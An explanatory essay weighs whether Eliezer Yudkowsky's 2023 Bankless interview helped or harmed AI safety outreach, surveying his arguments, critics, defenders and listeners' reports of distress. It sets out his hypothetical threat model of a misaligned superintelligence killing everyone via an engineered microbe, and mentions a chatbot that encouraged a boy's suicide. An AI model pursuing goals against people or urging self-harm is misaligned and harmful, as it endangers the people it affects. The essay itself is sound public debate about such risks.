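# Did Yudkowsky's 2023 Bankless interview help or harm AI safety outreach?

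## What Yudkowsky said in 2022 and on Bankless in 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and AI researcher who has worked for some twenty years on the danger that advanced AI will wipe out humanity. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and started the discussion site LessWrong. In an interview released on 20 February 2023, he told the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless that AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that he saw no plan likely to prevent it. People who share his worry have since argued, mostly on LessWrong and the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, about how such statements affect outreach, meaning efforts to inform, persuade or recruit people outside the AI safety field. Some think open despair puts audiences off and makes people anxious, while others think it is honest and alerts people to the danger.

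MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Its leaders had been losing confidence for years by the time of the interview. According to a later MIRI account, Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, wrote in December 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

### The argument he gave the hosts

Yudkowsky said ChatGPT itself posed zero danger. He worried about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all of humanity at every mental task. He compared it to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Predicting Stockfish's next move would require playing chess as well as Stockfish does, but anyone can predict that it will win. He said he likewise could not predict what a superintelligence would do, but he could predict that the world would end up the way the superintelligence preferred.

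Yudkowsky also argued that nobody knows how to choose an AI's preferences. Engineers train an AI by adjusting it until its outputs score well, but the goals it develops need not match what the score measures. He compared this to evolution. Natural selection optimised humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans use condoms and crave ice cream. Even leaving aside the subtleties of morality, he doubted that anyone could get a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. When the hosts asked why the AI would hate people, he answered that it would not, but that it would have other uses for their atoms.

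Sciences normally overcome this kind of ignorance by failing and trying again. The founders of AI research thought in 1955 that ten people could make real progress in a couple of months, and the field took about seventy years to reach ChatGPT. Yudkowsky thought that researchers would solve alignment too, given fifty years and unlimited retries, but that a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive to try again. In the scenario he sketched, it gets a laboratory to synthesise the parts of a new kind of microbe, and a few days later everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second.

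Yudkowsky said the AI companies were racing, with neither Microsoft nor Google willing to lose to the other. He asked the hosts to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of laundry detergent, that the weapon produced gold as it grew, and that it would ignite the atmosphere past some size nobody could calculate. The heads of the major AI labs seemed to him "openly contemptuous" of the problem.

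A listener could accept Yudkowsky's claim that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence and still doubt his claim that the first failure would leave no chance to try again. It is mainly the second claim that leads from a hard research problem to near-certain death. Yudkowsky told the hosts that his view was not the consensus, and he named Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, as his main technical critic.

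### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky had set out the attitude behind the interview almost eleven months earlier, in a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The post uses "dignity" as a unit for measuring humanity's log odds of survival, not in the sense of dying gracefully.

If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance from 1 to 2 per cent adds about one bit, as does raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent or from 50 to 67 per cent. On Yudkowsky's scale, the improvement from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent counts as much as the others, though someone who cares only whether humanity survives will find it hardly worth the effort.

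Yudkowsky had a practical reason for scoring things this way. Someone who can only work towards likely success, but believes success is very unlikely, is tempted to change that belief. He had watched people adopt a convenient assumption, reasoning that everyone would die anyway if it was false, and then base all their plans on it. He argued that they were no longer dealing with the real world and so couldn't use a piece of good luck if one came.

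Through much of the post, he warned against desperate acts. He wrote that drastic and unethical schemes to save the world work in thought experiments because thought experiments leave out the secondary damage. In real life, he argued, they would fail like everything else, and his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". He also answered an imagined question about outreach, which was why not lie about how much hope there is in order to gain resources. He rejected the idea because it would not save the world, and because the people misled would have no reason to believe anything they were told when real hope appeared and everyone needed to act together.

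He also addressed the opposite worry, that speaking plainly might make some people panic. He wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking anyone, and that it had worked no better than the other things he had tried. He now preferred to speak openly even if some of the people who overheard did unhelpful things. He had therefore already considered, at least in outline, the harm the Bankless interview might do, and accepted it.

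The post appeared on 1 April 2022, and in its last exchange a questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but immediately adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters got that desperate. When the questioner presses him on which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true. He was deliberately ambiguous because he wanted to leave people who might panic "an easy line of retreat".

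It also left supporters of MIRI unsure whether the institute had changed its policy. One reader complained that the final answer did not settle whether the post was a joke, and that others were still asking. Some readers took the post seriously. A reply on LessWrong, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised it as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival, and that "dying with dignity" is the mindset for doing so.

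A MIRI staff member eventually posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed. According to the clarification, the title and the answer to that last question were jokes, and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, with no more exaggeration than usual. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. A plurality of its research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low, but the staff as a whole were more divided than the title suggested. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. The sample is small, but three of the five gave humanity about a one in three chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

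### The interview of 20 February 2023

The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, presented the interview as serious and opened it with a warning. The written description of Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) says that the conversation gave the hosts an existential crisis and that "once you dive in, there's no going back". In a spoken introduction, which the two recorded after the interview, Adams advised people not to listen unless they were ready for a crisis of their own, and said he was "kind of serious about this". He had come away shaken and wanting to refute Yudkowsky, but he did not know enough to disagree. He said he valued Yudkowsky's honesty much as a patient might value a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness.

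Hoffman took it more lightly. He said he was someone who hears this sort of thing and goes on with his life, and he was surprised at how hard it had hit Adams. But he too said that they couldn't keep to their agenda, because "what was the point?" They had meant to spend the last part of the episode on how AI, cryptocurrency and the metaverse would fit together, but they dropped it after Adams told Yudkowsky that it all felt pointless.

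Adams asked what a good outcome would look like. "It looks like me being wrong," Yudkowsky said, and wrong in a direction that made the problem easier. He compared this to a mistake in a first rocket that sends it twice as high on half the fuel. Later Hoffman asked whether all hope was lost. Yudkowsky said he would keep fighting until the end, which he would not do if he had literally zero hope, and that this was how to go down fighting with dignity. He was on a sabbatical, somewhat burned out and not in good health, and he said he wished he had prettier things to say.

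The hosts then asked what a listener should do, and this was the weakest part of the interview as outreach. "I don't have really good answers," Yudkowsky said. He suggested that people with an unusual gift for finding flaws in secure systems might try alignment, and that anyone who thought of an alternative to present-day AI methods should keep quiet about it. He trusted MIRI and Redwood Research, a small alignment laboratory, not to waste donations, but he was not sure what MIRI would do with another $50 million, and he advised rich cryptocurrency investors against founding their own research groups. He said himself that he was sounding disorganised. In research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, "efficacy" means the belief that an available action works and that one can take it. Yudkowsky described a very large threat but gave his audience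 little reason to believe they could do anything effective about it.

He also put little faith in educating the public. He credited himself and MIRI with keeping the world from walking into the danger completely blind, and thought that even if only a tenth of people could grasp the argument, that would still be a lot of people. "But then what do they do?" he asked. Adams returned to the terminal diagnosis and asked how long the patient had. Yudkowsky said perhaps three years, perhaps fifteen; he could not really see fifty. Adams also asked for the names of other doctors, and Yudkowsky gave him several, including the economist Robin Hanson, an old opponent. The hosts followed up on Hanson, and eight numbered episodes later Bankless released *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*.

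Adams had heard Yudkowsky on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018 and thought he now sounded more dire than ever. Yudkowsky agreed that something had changed. He had run out of things to try, and AI had become alarming enough that he could say what he had long thought without people finding it incomprehensible. He therefore sounded bleaker partly because he had chosen to speak more candidly. He said any remaining hope lay in a technical solution, since technical problems can at least be solved in principle, and that people who hoped for a political solution had not understood how easily AI could destroy the world. By contrast, MIRI (2024) later announced in a newsletter that its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change, because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development.

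For his last question, Adams asked Yudkowsky what he hoped people would take from the episode. Yudkowsky had no concrete hopes. He called his appearance an experiment and said he mostly expected it to do "more harm than good in the modal universe", meaning the most likely course of events.

The harm Yudkowsky had in mind was that a bunch of people would turn up with a "brilliant, clever idea" of a kind he had been arguing against in 2003. He was not predicting that his gloom would make listeners anxious or discredit the cause, though the hosts did worry in their introduction about how the episode would affect listeners' state of mind. He thought it possible, but unlikely, that somebody with "the proper level of pessimism" would hear the episode and think of something he had missed. His one message was not to make things worse, and he conceded that this was not much of a message for someone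 pointing people at the field.

Bankless always ends with action items. Adams was not sure where to send people and settled on MIRI's website. The next day, he and Hoffman released Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), a half-hour conversation about the interview. They normally keep these conversations for paying subscribers, but they made this one free to everyone, saying that the fate of humanity might depend on it.

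### The follow-up Q&A

Yudkowsky came back soon afterwards to answer questions from the Bankless audience. Adams told him that some listeners were dismissing his view as "Doomerism", the latest in a long line of predictions that the world was about to end. (A "doomer", in the usual and often hostile sense, is someone who expects AI to cause human extinction.)

He replied with arithmetic. Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating from few cases, gives the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after it has happened s times in n trials. Someone who knew only that nuclear weapons and AI had each been predicted to destroy the world, and that nuclear weapons had not, would have one trial and no destroyed world, which gives 1/3. Counting every other failed prophecy lowers the figure further. Yudkowsky's point was that such sums measure only how often prophets have been right, so they are no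 guide to AI. He argued that nuclear war has not happened because everyone could see what it would bring and nobody stood to profit by starting one, whereas AI pays its builders well until disaster strikes. To find out whether he was right, people would have to study the technology and stop psychoanalysing those who talked about it.

This reply is logically sound enough, but it has an obvious problem for a general audience. As Adams had already admitted, most listeners cannot judge the technical case and must decide whether to trust the man making it.

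Hoffman said that if he kept looking for ways out, he would feel he was in the bargaining phase of death. The episode had shaken Adams more than Hoffman, and Hoffman passed on a listener's theory that this was because Adams had children. Yudkowsky compared the remaining hope to that of a patient with stage four cancer whose body might suddenly rally. Adams got a more hopeful ending from him by asking how humanity might still be flourishing in a hundred years. Yudkowsky said that somebody would have solved alignment, and he described a future of "beings of light having lots of fun", with the Earth perhaps kept as a park.

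### What would count as help or harm

Whether all this helped or harmed outreach depends on four effects, which can occur separately. Attention is how many people heard the argument and how many of them went looking for more. Persuasion is whether they came to think the danger was real, which depends partly on whether they found Yudkowsky credible. Recruitment is whether capable people then started to work on the problem, or to fund or campaign for those who do. Yudkowsky's forecast of harm concerns recruitment, because he expected newcomers to bring old mistakes with them. Distress covers what the hosts warned about, especially doom anxiety. This term, which is not a medical diagnosis, means distress caused by believing that AI will soon kill everyone. Adams, the first listener whose reaction is on record, could not answer the argument, was badly shaken, and still did not know what to tell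 his audience to do.

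## What critics and defenders argued

Adams had not known enough to disagree with Yudkowsky, but within weeks people who knew enough to do so were publishing long technical replies. Meanwhile, a second dispute, mostly among people who share at least some of Yudkowsky's worry, was about whether he makes the case well and whether he should be the one making it. That dispute was still going on in 2026. Much of the writing in it concerns his later appearances, so it applies to the Bankless interview only where he did the same things there.

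### Jargon and tangents

Some critics think Yudkowsky loses newcomers because they can't follow him. One argued on LessWrong that his earlier attempts had sometimes backfired because he relied too much on metaphor and too little on logic. This critic preferred to start from two of the field's core ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

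The critic had recently tried to explain the basics of AI safety to their father, who missed the point and concluded that it is risky to give powerful tools to people with the wrong values. It worked better to compare the risk to people building a highway over an anthill, who don't hate the ants but don't care about them. The critic still held that an analogy should support a precise idea and never replace it. But the father's response suggests that newcomers need analogies more than the critic's advice implies.

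Another reader replied that the ideas are hard to convey. After more than a year of studying the subject, this reader still could not explain it to friends in a university IT faculty. The reader added that speaking to the public takes practice and that Yudkowsky had improved, most recently in an interview with the podcaster Robinson Erhardt. The critic agreed that the ideas are hard to convey.

The *Full Transcript* of the Bankless interview only partly supports the complaint. When Adams asked how superintelligence differs from general intelligence, Yudkowsky used the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know, to explain. He wondered aloud whether his audience would know it, and Adams told him they were all crypto investors, so the example suited them well. His extinction scenario was much harder to follow because it involved "diamondoid bacteria"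 and Van der Waals forces, which he did not explain. The hosts were partly to blame for the tangents, since Adams admitted that he had sometimes asked a lot of questions at once.

Readers who know the field complain less about vocabulary than about the lack of testable claims, which simpler language would not fix. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), by MIRI's communications manager Gretta Duleba, explained how the institute meant to address the public. One such reader responded that MIRI's arguments were hard to answer because they depended on analogies and vague claims instead of models that anyone could check.

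### Near-certainty

Some critics object to Yudkowsky's near-certainty because they think his forecast is false, while others think it is an ineffective way to persuade people. If the forecast is false, presenting it more persuasively would only mislead more people.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent, thought Yudkowsky's case was wrong. He had noticed that optimists tended not to engage with Yudkowsky's specific arguments, so he responded to the interview claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (March 2023). For example, Yudkowsky had used the human craving for ice cream to show that training can produce goals nobody intended. Pope replied that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution never had the chance to correct the craving, whereas engineers can see a model doing something they dislike and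 train it to stop.

A commenter replied that, with one exception, Pope's account of why humans like ice cream was basically the one Yudkowsky would give. If so, Pope and Yudkowsky mostly agree about humans and disagree about whether AI developers will have the chance to make the correction that evolution could not make. Yudkowsky thinks they won't, because nobody could retrain a superintelligence that had already gone wrong. A better speaker could have explained that disagreement more clearly to the Bankless audience without being able to settle it.

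Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's whole scenario. It requires a single project that hardly anyone has noticed to outgrow everything else before anyone can react, and the project's goals to change radically as it grows. Hanson told the writer Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that innovations have usually made modest differences to particular industries or regions, and that any one organisation is a small part of the world. He pointed out that companies are already more capable than any individual, and that they already improve themselves, but slowly. He put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1 per cent.

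Hanson also appeared on Bankless, in the episode *We're Not Going to Die*, released on 15 April 2023. He argued that a civil war between many AIs was more likely than domination by one, and that regulating AI was a greater threat than AI itself. At the start, the hosts introduced him as the answer to the "existential dread" they had felt after Yudkowsky's interview. So in their case, the discussion continued despite Yudkowsky's near-certainty. They looked for someone to contradict it, and Yudkowsky had given them Hanson's name.

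Under the LessWrong post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an opponent of Hanson's saw no reason to be more than 90 per cent sure that AI would advance at a survivable pace. Hanson replied that this was only an appeal to uncertainty, and that the doom scenario required several other assumptions. His logic was right, because not knowing how fast AI will advance is a good reason to worry but isn't enough by itself to make anyone nearly certain of extinction.

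The critic who had found MIRI's arguments too vague also complained that they yielded no new predictions about what would happen before extinction. This critic put the risk of extinction this century below 20 per cent and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80. Someone replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another reader accepted the comparison but noted that the same scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070. A layperson who hears a confident forecast without earlier predictions to check has little basis for judging it except the speaker.

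A comment under Pope's post shows the complaint about persuasion more clearly. The commenter, a self-described "noob", accepted that there was a danger and said that Yudkowsky made a lot of sense in the abstract, but found a figure of nearly 100 per cent "very questionable" because AI might well cause some smaller disaster first and frighten governments into a moratorium.

Yet a much lower probability of doom than Yudkowsky's can still alarm listeners. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty inside an AI lab, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky had named on Bankless as his main technical critic. Christiano expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust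 alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. A listener can accept this frightening claim without believing that extinction is nearly certain.

A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) warned that people have learned to ignore anyone who asks them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed that such appeals do a lot of damage. Another commenter, who does not share Soares's near-certainty about extinction, thought people could say just as boldly that the threat is real and society should be doing more about it.

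Some listeners liked Yudkowsky's certainty. Hanania found his "arrogant doomerism" charming and thought it explained Yudkowsky's success in spreading his ideas. But Hanania then discovered Yudkowsky's old debates with Hanson, whom he also trusted, and after talking with Hanson he was much more optimistic that his children would reach adulthood.

### An eccentric spokesman

Yudkowsky's faults as a speaker matter more because people outside the field judge it by him. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, though it does have "a central figure", Yudkowsky, so they argued against the book he had just published with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

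That same year Yudkowsky was a guest of Ezra Klein, a New York Times journalist with a popular podcast. One LessWrong reader counted Klein among the mainstream commentators most sympathetic to fears of extinction, so the audience should have been friendly. Klein suggested that developers could keep correcting AI systems that already do roughly what people want. Several readers thought Yudkowsky never answered him clearly, and one said he seemed too disdainful of the idea to engage with it. Another reader's friend, a fan of Klein's, got lost listening to the episode. Yudkowsky also cited a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, as an example of behavior nobody had programmed. One reader remarked that most people telling that story would at least have mentioned that the boy died.

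Other listeners were kinder. One, partway through the interview, was impressed and credited media training. Another, who had admired Yudkowsky in longer interviews, blamed the format for giving him too little time to lead Klein through the argument. Most of these people already knew the subject and were guessing how the interview would sound to someone who didn't. The reaction of the friend who got lost is better evidence, but it comes from only one person.

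In May 2026 a LessWrong user made a harsher criticism in *Please Be Serious*, which ends by asking Yudkowsky to "please stop making public appearances". The post appeared within a week of 5 May, when Doom Debates, a podcast about AI extinction, announced a debate between Yudkowsky and an anonymous "AI lab director" who had offered $10,000 for it. The director interrupted, yelled and swore, and Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit with goggles and a hat. The user argued that well-known people are careful about whom they appear with, to protect their reputations, and that Yudkowsky especially needed to avoid looking strange because he had not finished high school and was not, in the user's opinion, a charismatic speaker. The user also thanked him for his work and hoped he would go on writing.

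One critique relies mainly on a poll from a Reddit forum for followers of the podcaster Sam Harris. Asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, 300 of 571 respondents, or about 53 per cent, said no. A defender thought that getting some 45 per cent of people to take him seriously was a good achievement for someone with such an alarming conclusion. The critic objected that the poll had not asked whether respondents agreed with Yudkowsky, and called it the best evidence available on how he comes across to a general audience. The poll is poor evidence for either of them because respondents chose to take part, came from one podcaster's following, and were not asked the same question before they had heard of Yudkowsky.

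Other replies went further in his defence. One commenter said that founding a large nonprofit and writing a well-known book are much rarer credentials than a college degree. Another compared him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric campaigner for free software, whose movement also had conventional spokesmen. This commenter argued that Yudkowsky reaches unusual people, who have been unusually good at spreading his ideas, while others in suits reach everyone else. A third admitted having no proof but guessed that the public is so tired of polished professionals that odd clothes might not hurt. Three days after the release, the programme for a follow-up show by Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates!*, included a six-minute segment on why Yudkowsky had worn steampunk.

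According to *Please Be Serious*, Yudkowsky neglects his reputation because he thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway. That would be odd given his essay "Death with Dignity", in which every small improvement in humanity's odds counts, however bad they are. By that standard, a hat that made even a few influential people stop listening would be a loss. Wearing it would be consistent with the essay only if he thought the effect was negligible or that he had done his part.

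When a LessWrong user complained about his rudeness online, Yudkowsky answered that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working". He said he was tired and had already tried to change when he was younger and better able to learn. If people insisted that he be polite, he would stop talking. He said the main plan was for other people to address the audiences that minded his manner. MIRI had taken a similar position in 2024, when Duleba wrote that the institute was not trying to increase his fame and might "invest heavily in a spokesperson who is not Eliezer" if it could find the right one. This is close to what his critics want, although they want him to stop speaking publicly now, while MIRI wants other people to speak as well.

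Strong forecasts may also damage credibility later. In 2022 a reader of "Death with Dignity" predicted that human-level AI would arrive some time before anything capable of killing everyone, and that people would then laugh at Yudkowsky and his associates because everyone was still alive. Yudkowsky's forecast is about superintelligence, so surviving human-level AI for a while would not refute it. But people who remember only "we're all going to die" may not make that distinction.

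### The defence from honesty

Yudkowsky's defenders often reply that he told people what he believed. MIRI made this approach its policy. Duleba rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of opinions that politicians find acceptable and build up credibility for later. "We are simply telling the truth as we know it," she wrote. Her first reason was that many other organisations already offered a milder message in public while their staff agreed with MIRI in private. She also argued that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Finally, MIRI wanted governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and she thought nobody would do that after hearing a watered-down case.

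All three are predictions about what will work, and evidence could prove any of them wrong. Duleba accepted this. She expected some people to discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, and thought it very likely that MIRI was making some mistakes. Another MIRI staff member, in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, distinguished two qualities that critics of Yudkowsky's clothes tend to treat as one: "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not".

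Soares offered some evidence in MIRI's essay on courage. He recalled urging guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest said only that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also described the search for endorsements of the book, in which he and Yudkowsky did not soften their message. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. But few of the famous strangers they wrote to responded, most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly.

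These results are encouraging for the book, but Soares chose the cases, and the readers were responding to a carefully edited text. The results are weaker evidence about an unprepared conversation on a cryptocurrency podcast. Soares had also argued with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed, while Soares thought its backers should have talked openly about extinction. The endorsements moved the friend somewhat towards Soares's view, but the friend added that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023, when the Bankless interview took place.

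Yudkowsky would have misled the Bankless hosts if he had told them he thought things would probably turn out fine, or had discussed only some lesser danger. Honesty is therefore a sound defence against any critic who wanted him to do either. Soares gave the example of someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but talks to officials about terrorists with bioweapons, because that is easier to agree with. Everything the speaker says may be true, but the officials come away with a false idea of what the speaker fears.

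Most of the critics asked for plainer explanations, better preparation, different clothes or another speaker, none of which requires anyone to hide a belief. Soares himself made this distinction in a footnote, writing that by cowardice he meant the content of what people say, "not the tone or demeanor", and he acknowledged that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. In the LessWrong version, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he added that a brave speaker could tell a senator what he believes, say that the senator need not agree, and offer to explain his reasons.

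It is also unclear which claims a speaker should make first. One commenter advised against treating a claim as obvious when the audience has never considered it, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. He states his own concerns plainly, but he starts with the more easily accepted claim that AI is a very big deal and marks the idea that an AI might want to take our stuff as more contentious. Soares agreed that it is usually kind and helpful to keep track of what the other person already believes. Yudkowsky did some of this on Bankless when he told the hosts that his view was not the consensus and named people who disagreed. He did not offer them a smaller claim they could accept while they considered the larger one.

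Yudkowsky could also be honest and still choose where to speak. He did not have to debate a man who shouted at him, and even a commenter who thought the steampunk outfit did not hurt his credibility agreed that it is probably wise to avoid anonymous opponents. The choice of Bankless is easier to defend, because the hosts were curious and gave him plenty of time.

Yudkowsky told the hosts truthfully that he had no good answers for listeners who wanted to help. He could not honestly have invented any, but he could have prepared a few modest suggestions. MIRI had some by May 2024, when Duleba asked readers to talk to their friends and family about the danger, share MIRI's introductory material and report whether it helped, and vote with AI in mind.

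## What listeners and readers reported

Some readers and listeners described how Yudkowsky had affected them, while critics and defenders mostly guessed how he would affect other people. Most of these first-hand accounts concern "Death with Dignity" or warnings about AI in general, and only a few concern the Bankless interview. Many come from LessWrong or the EA Forum, where people probably knew the argument already.

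### Distress

One reader commented under "Death with Dignity" that the post had "literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on living with the idea that humanity is doomed. The reader thought some people coped fine, but guessed that the idea badly hurt 10 to 40 per cent of AI researchers. If so, even someone who cared only about humanity's odds of survival would want better guidance, because it would keep those researchers working.

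A climate activist replied that some members of their movement had become too depressed to act, and that this had become a primary threat to its work. The movement had started running trainings on the problem, and burnout had fallen. Members had also found that they didn't need to be optimistic to have hope that moved them to act. If the same is true of AI, a speaker can give a bleak forecast without paralysing the audience. But Yudkowsky gave his Bankless listeners almost nothing to do, whereas the climate activists had plenty.

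So many people posted ways of coping after "Death with Dignity" that Scammell and DivineMango (2022) gathered them in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. They warned that conversations about doom can worsen existing mental health conditions and told anyone in crisis to consult a professional. Contributors included Gretta Duleba, later MIRI's communications manager. Another contributor compared a 2 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1 per cent) or of cancer (about 14 per cent), which people live with while still making plans. The comparison works only if the risk is fairly small, as Scammell and DivineMango noted, so it is no comfort to anyone who believes Yudkowsky.

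They updated the list in April 2023, two months after the interview, and wrote that it seemed more important than ever. They attributed this to the past year's large leaps in AI capabilities and did not cite the interview as a reason.

The list's recommended starting point is "A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom", which a LessWrong writer known as Ruby published in April 2022. Ruby told people to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and not act rashly or unilaterally. Ruby wrote the guide after several events that month made many people much more pessimistic, so Yudkowsky's post was probably not the only cause of the distress the guide addressed.

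In 2025 Ruby published a longer "slow" guide, because the first had not fully explained how to live while expecting everyone to die within a decade or two. Ruby compared this to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone had the illness. Ruby had become a parent the year before and did not know whether the child would reach adolescence. Ruby's account makes it more plausible that Adams took the interview so hard because he had children.

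The slow guide borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings instead of fighting them. Ruby rejected any comfort that depended on believing something false or on refusing to think about the danger. Ruby also warned that predicting doom can make people depressed and that depression makes their predictions gloomier. So someone who reports doom anxiety may have found a bleak forecast more convincing because they were already low.

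Apart from the hosts' own distress on air, the clearest report about the interview itself is a comment under a transcript on the EA Forum. The commenter called the interview important and timely and encouraged everybody to listen, but told them to expect to be alarmed, depressed, angry and "existentially troubled for days afterwards". The commenter was presumably describing their own reaction and evidently thought the distress was worth it. The only other comment came from someone who had searched for "diamondoid bacteria" and wondered why only Yudkowsky and people quoting him used the phrase online. His extinction scenario seems to have made this listener suspicious.

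### Despair and morale

Distress harms outreach most if it makes people give up. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *A Dialogue with Myself Concerning Eliezer Yudkowsky*, blamed Yudkowsky's way of communicating for leaving people feeling alone and paralysed. A user called AI_WAIFU had made a similar complaint under "Death with Dignity". AI_WAIFU wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds, and predicted that the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". AI_WAIFU reacted with defiance, however, and promised to make a plan and get to work.

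A colleague of Yudkowsky's liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought people who adopted AI_WAIFU's attitude might lose touch with reality, while those who adopted Yudkowsky's might lose motivation. He would not recommend the language of dignity to everyone doing good work, because minds differ too much. Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, which would keep the forecast and might motivate people better.

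Jeffrey Ladish made much the same point when he urged people to "play to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing toward the few draws that could still win. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he said his advice differed from Yudkowsky's in connotation, not strategy. He associated looking for outs with a careful, engaged player, and "dying with dignity" with a terminally ill patient who is peaceful but no longer fighting. Adams and Yudkowsky both used the image of terminal illness on Bankless, so listeners heard the more resigned version.

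Other readers took "dignity" to mean resolve. One mostly agreed with the interpretation of Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture. This reader wrote that soldiers facing awful odds decide to fight to their last breath rather than persuade themselves that a miracle will save them. The reader thought everyone should try the attitude for an hour or two, and that anyone who found it harmful would not use it. That is reasonable advice about an attitude, but it helps less with distress at the forecast itself, since the reader who cried could reject the idea of dignity and still believe that everyone was going to die.

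Some readers proposed the kind of scheme Yudkowsky had warned against. One wrote that a cornered rat should always fight. The suggestions that followed included time travel and a pair of researchers with free access to methamphetamine and LSD, one of whom would control an electrode in the other's pleasure centre. Someone replied, advising the person to "exhale, step back" and not to damage the reputations of people doing careful work. It is hard to tell how serious these suggestions were, but they resemble the bad ideas Yudkowsky later expected the interview to attract.

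The argument about morale returned in October 2023, when MIRI announced new leadership and a greater emphasis on communication. A commenter asked why MIRI thought open despair would work when other organisations find that good morale works better. The commenter expected MIRI to answer that despair was the accurate response, and objected that facts do not dictate a particular emotion. The commenter also thought that a "Team Optimism" had formed to oppose a "Team Despair", so some people might be adopting beliefs to show which side they were on.

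Someone replied that this reversed the order of events. In their account, optimistic people kept failing to take in the arguments until a few speakers decided to be extremely blunt, and the two camps formed afterwards. Even if that is right, the bluntness may have hardened the opposition. Both commenters were discussing MIRI's tone over several years, and neither offered evidence about the Bankless audience.

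### The charge from LeCun and Chollet

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun said that calling smarter-than-human AI a threat to humanity's existence was dangerously irresponsible, and he accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering that hurt people. Yudkowsky pointed out that LeCun was a leading employee of Facebook, which he said had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. That remark does not answer LeCun's charge, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it excused his own conduct.

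Some LessWrong readers thought LeCun had brought up frightened people to avoid a serious debate. But another recalled that when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yudkowsky for advice for high school students, Yudkowsky told them not to expect to live long, which could upset a teenager.

LeCun and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, later made a broader charge, reported in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. A Twitter user had shared messages from an online chat run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. According to the article, one person reported months of grief, another had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing, and a third described six months of panic about saving their family. LeCun responded that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate".

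Chollet had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. He had also heard from people who had stopped saving because they expected AI to bring abundance. So the belief that AI will soon transform everything can lead people to abandon their plans even if they expect a wonderful result.

The messages are good evidence that their writers were distressed, but not that they had given up, because they had joined a campaign's chat. LeCun also complained that a small number of radicals with rich donors had major influence on policymakers. Perhaps most frightened people give up while a few campaign, but in that case the warnings have still moved some people to act. LeCun accepted that fear can focus energy on finding solutions, and that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it is frightening.

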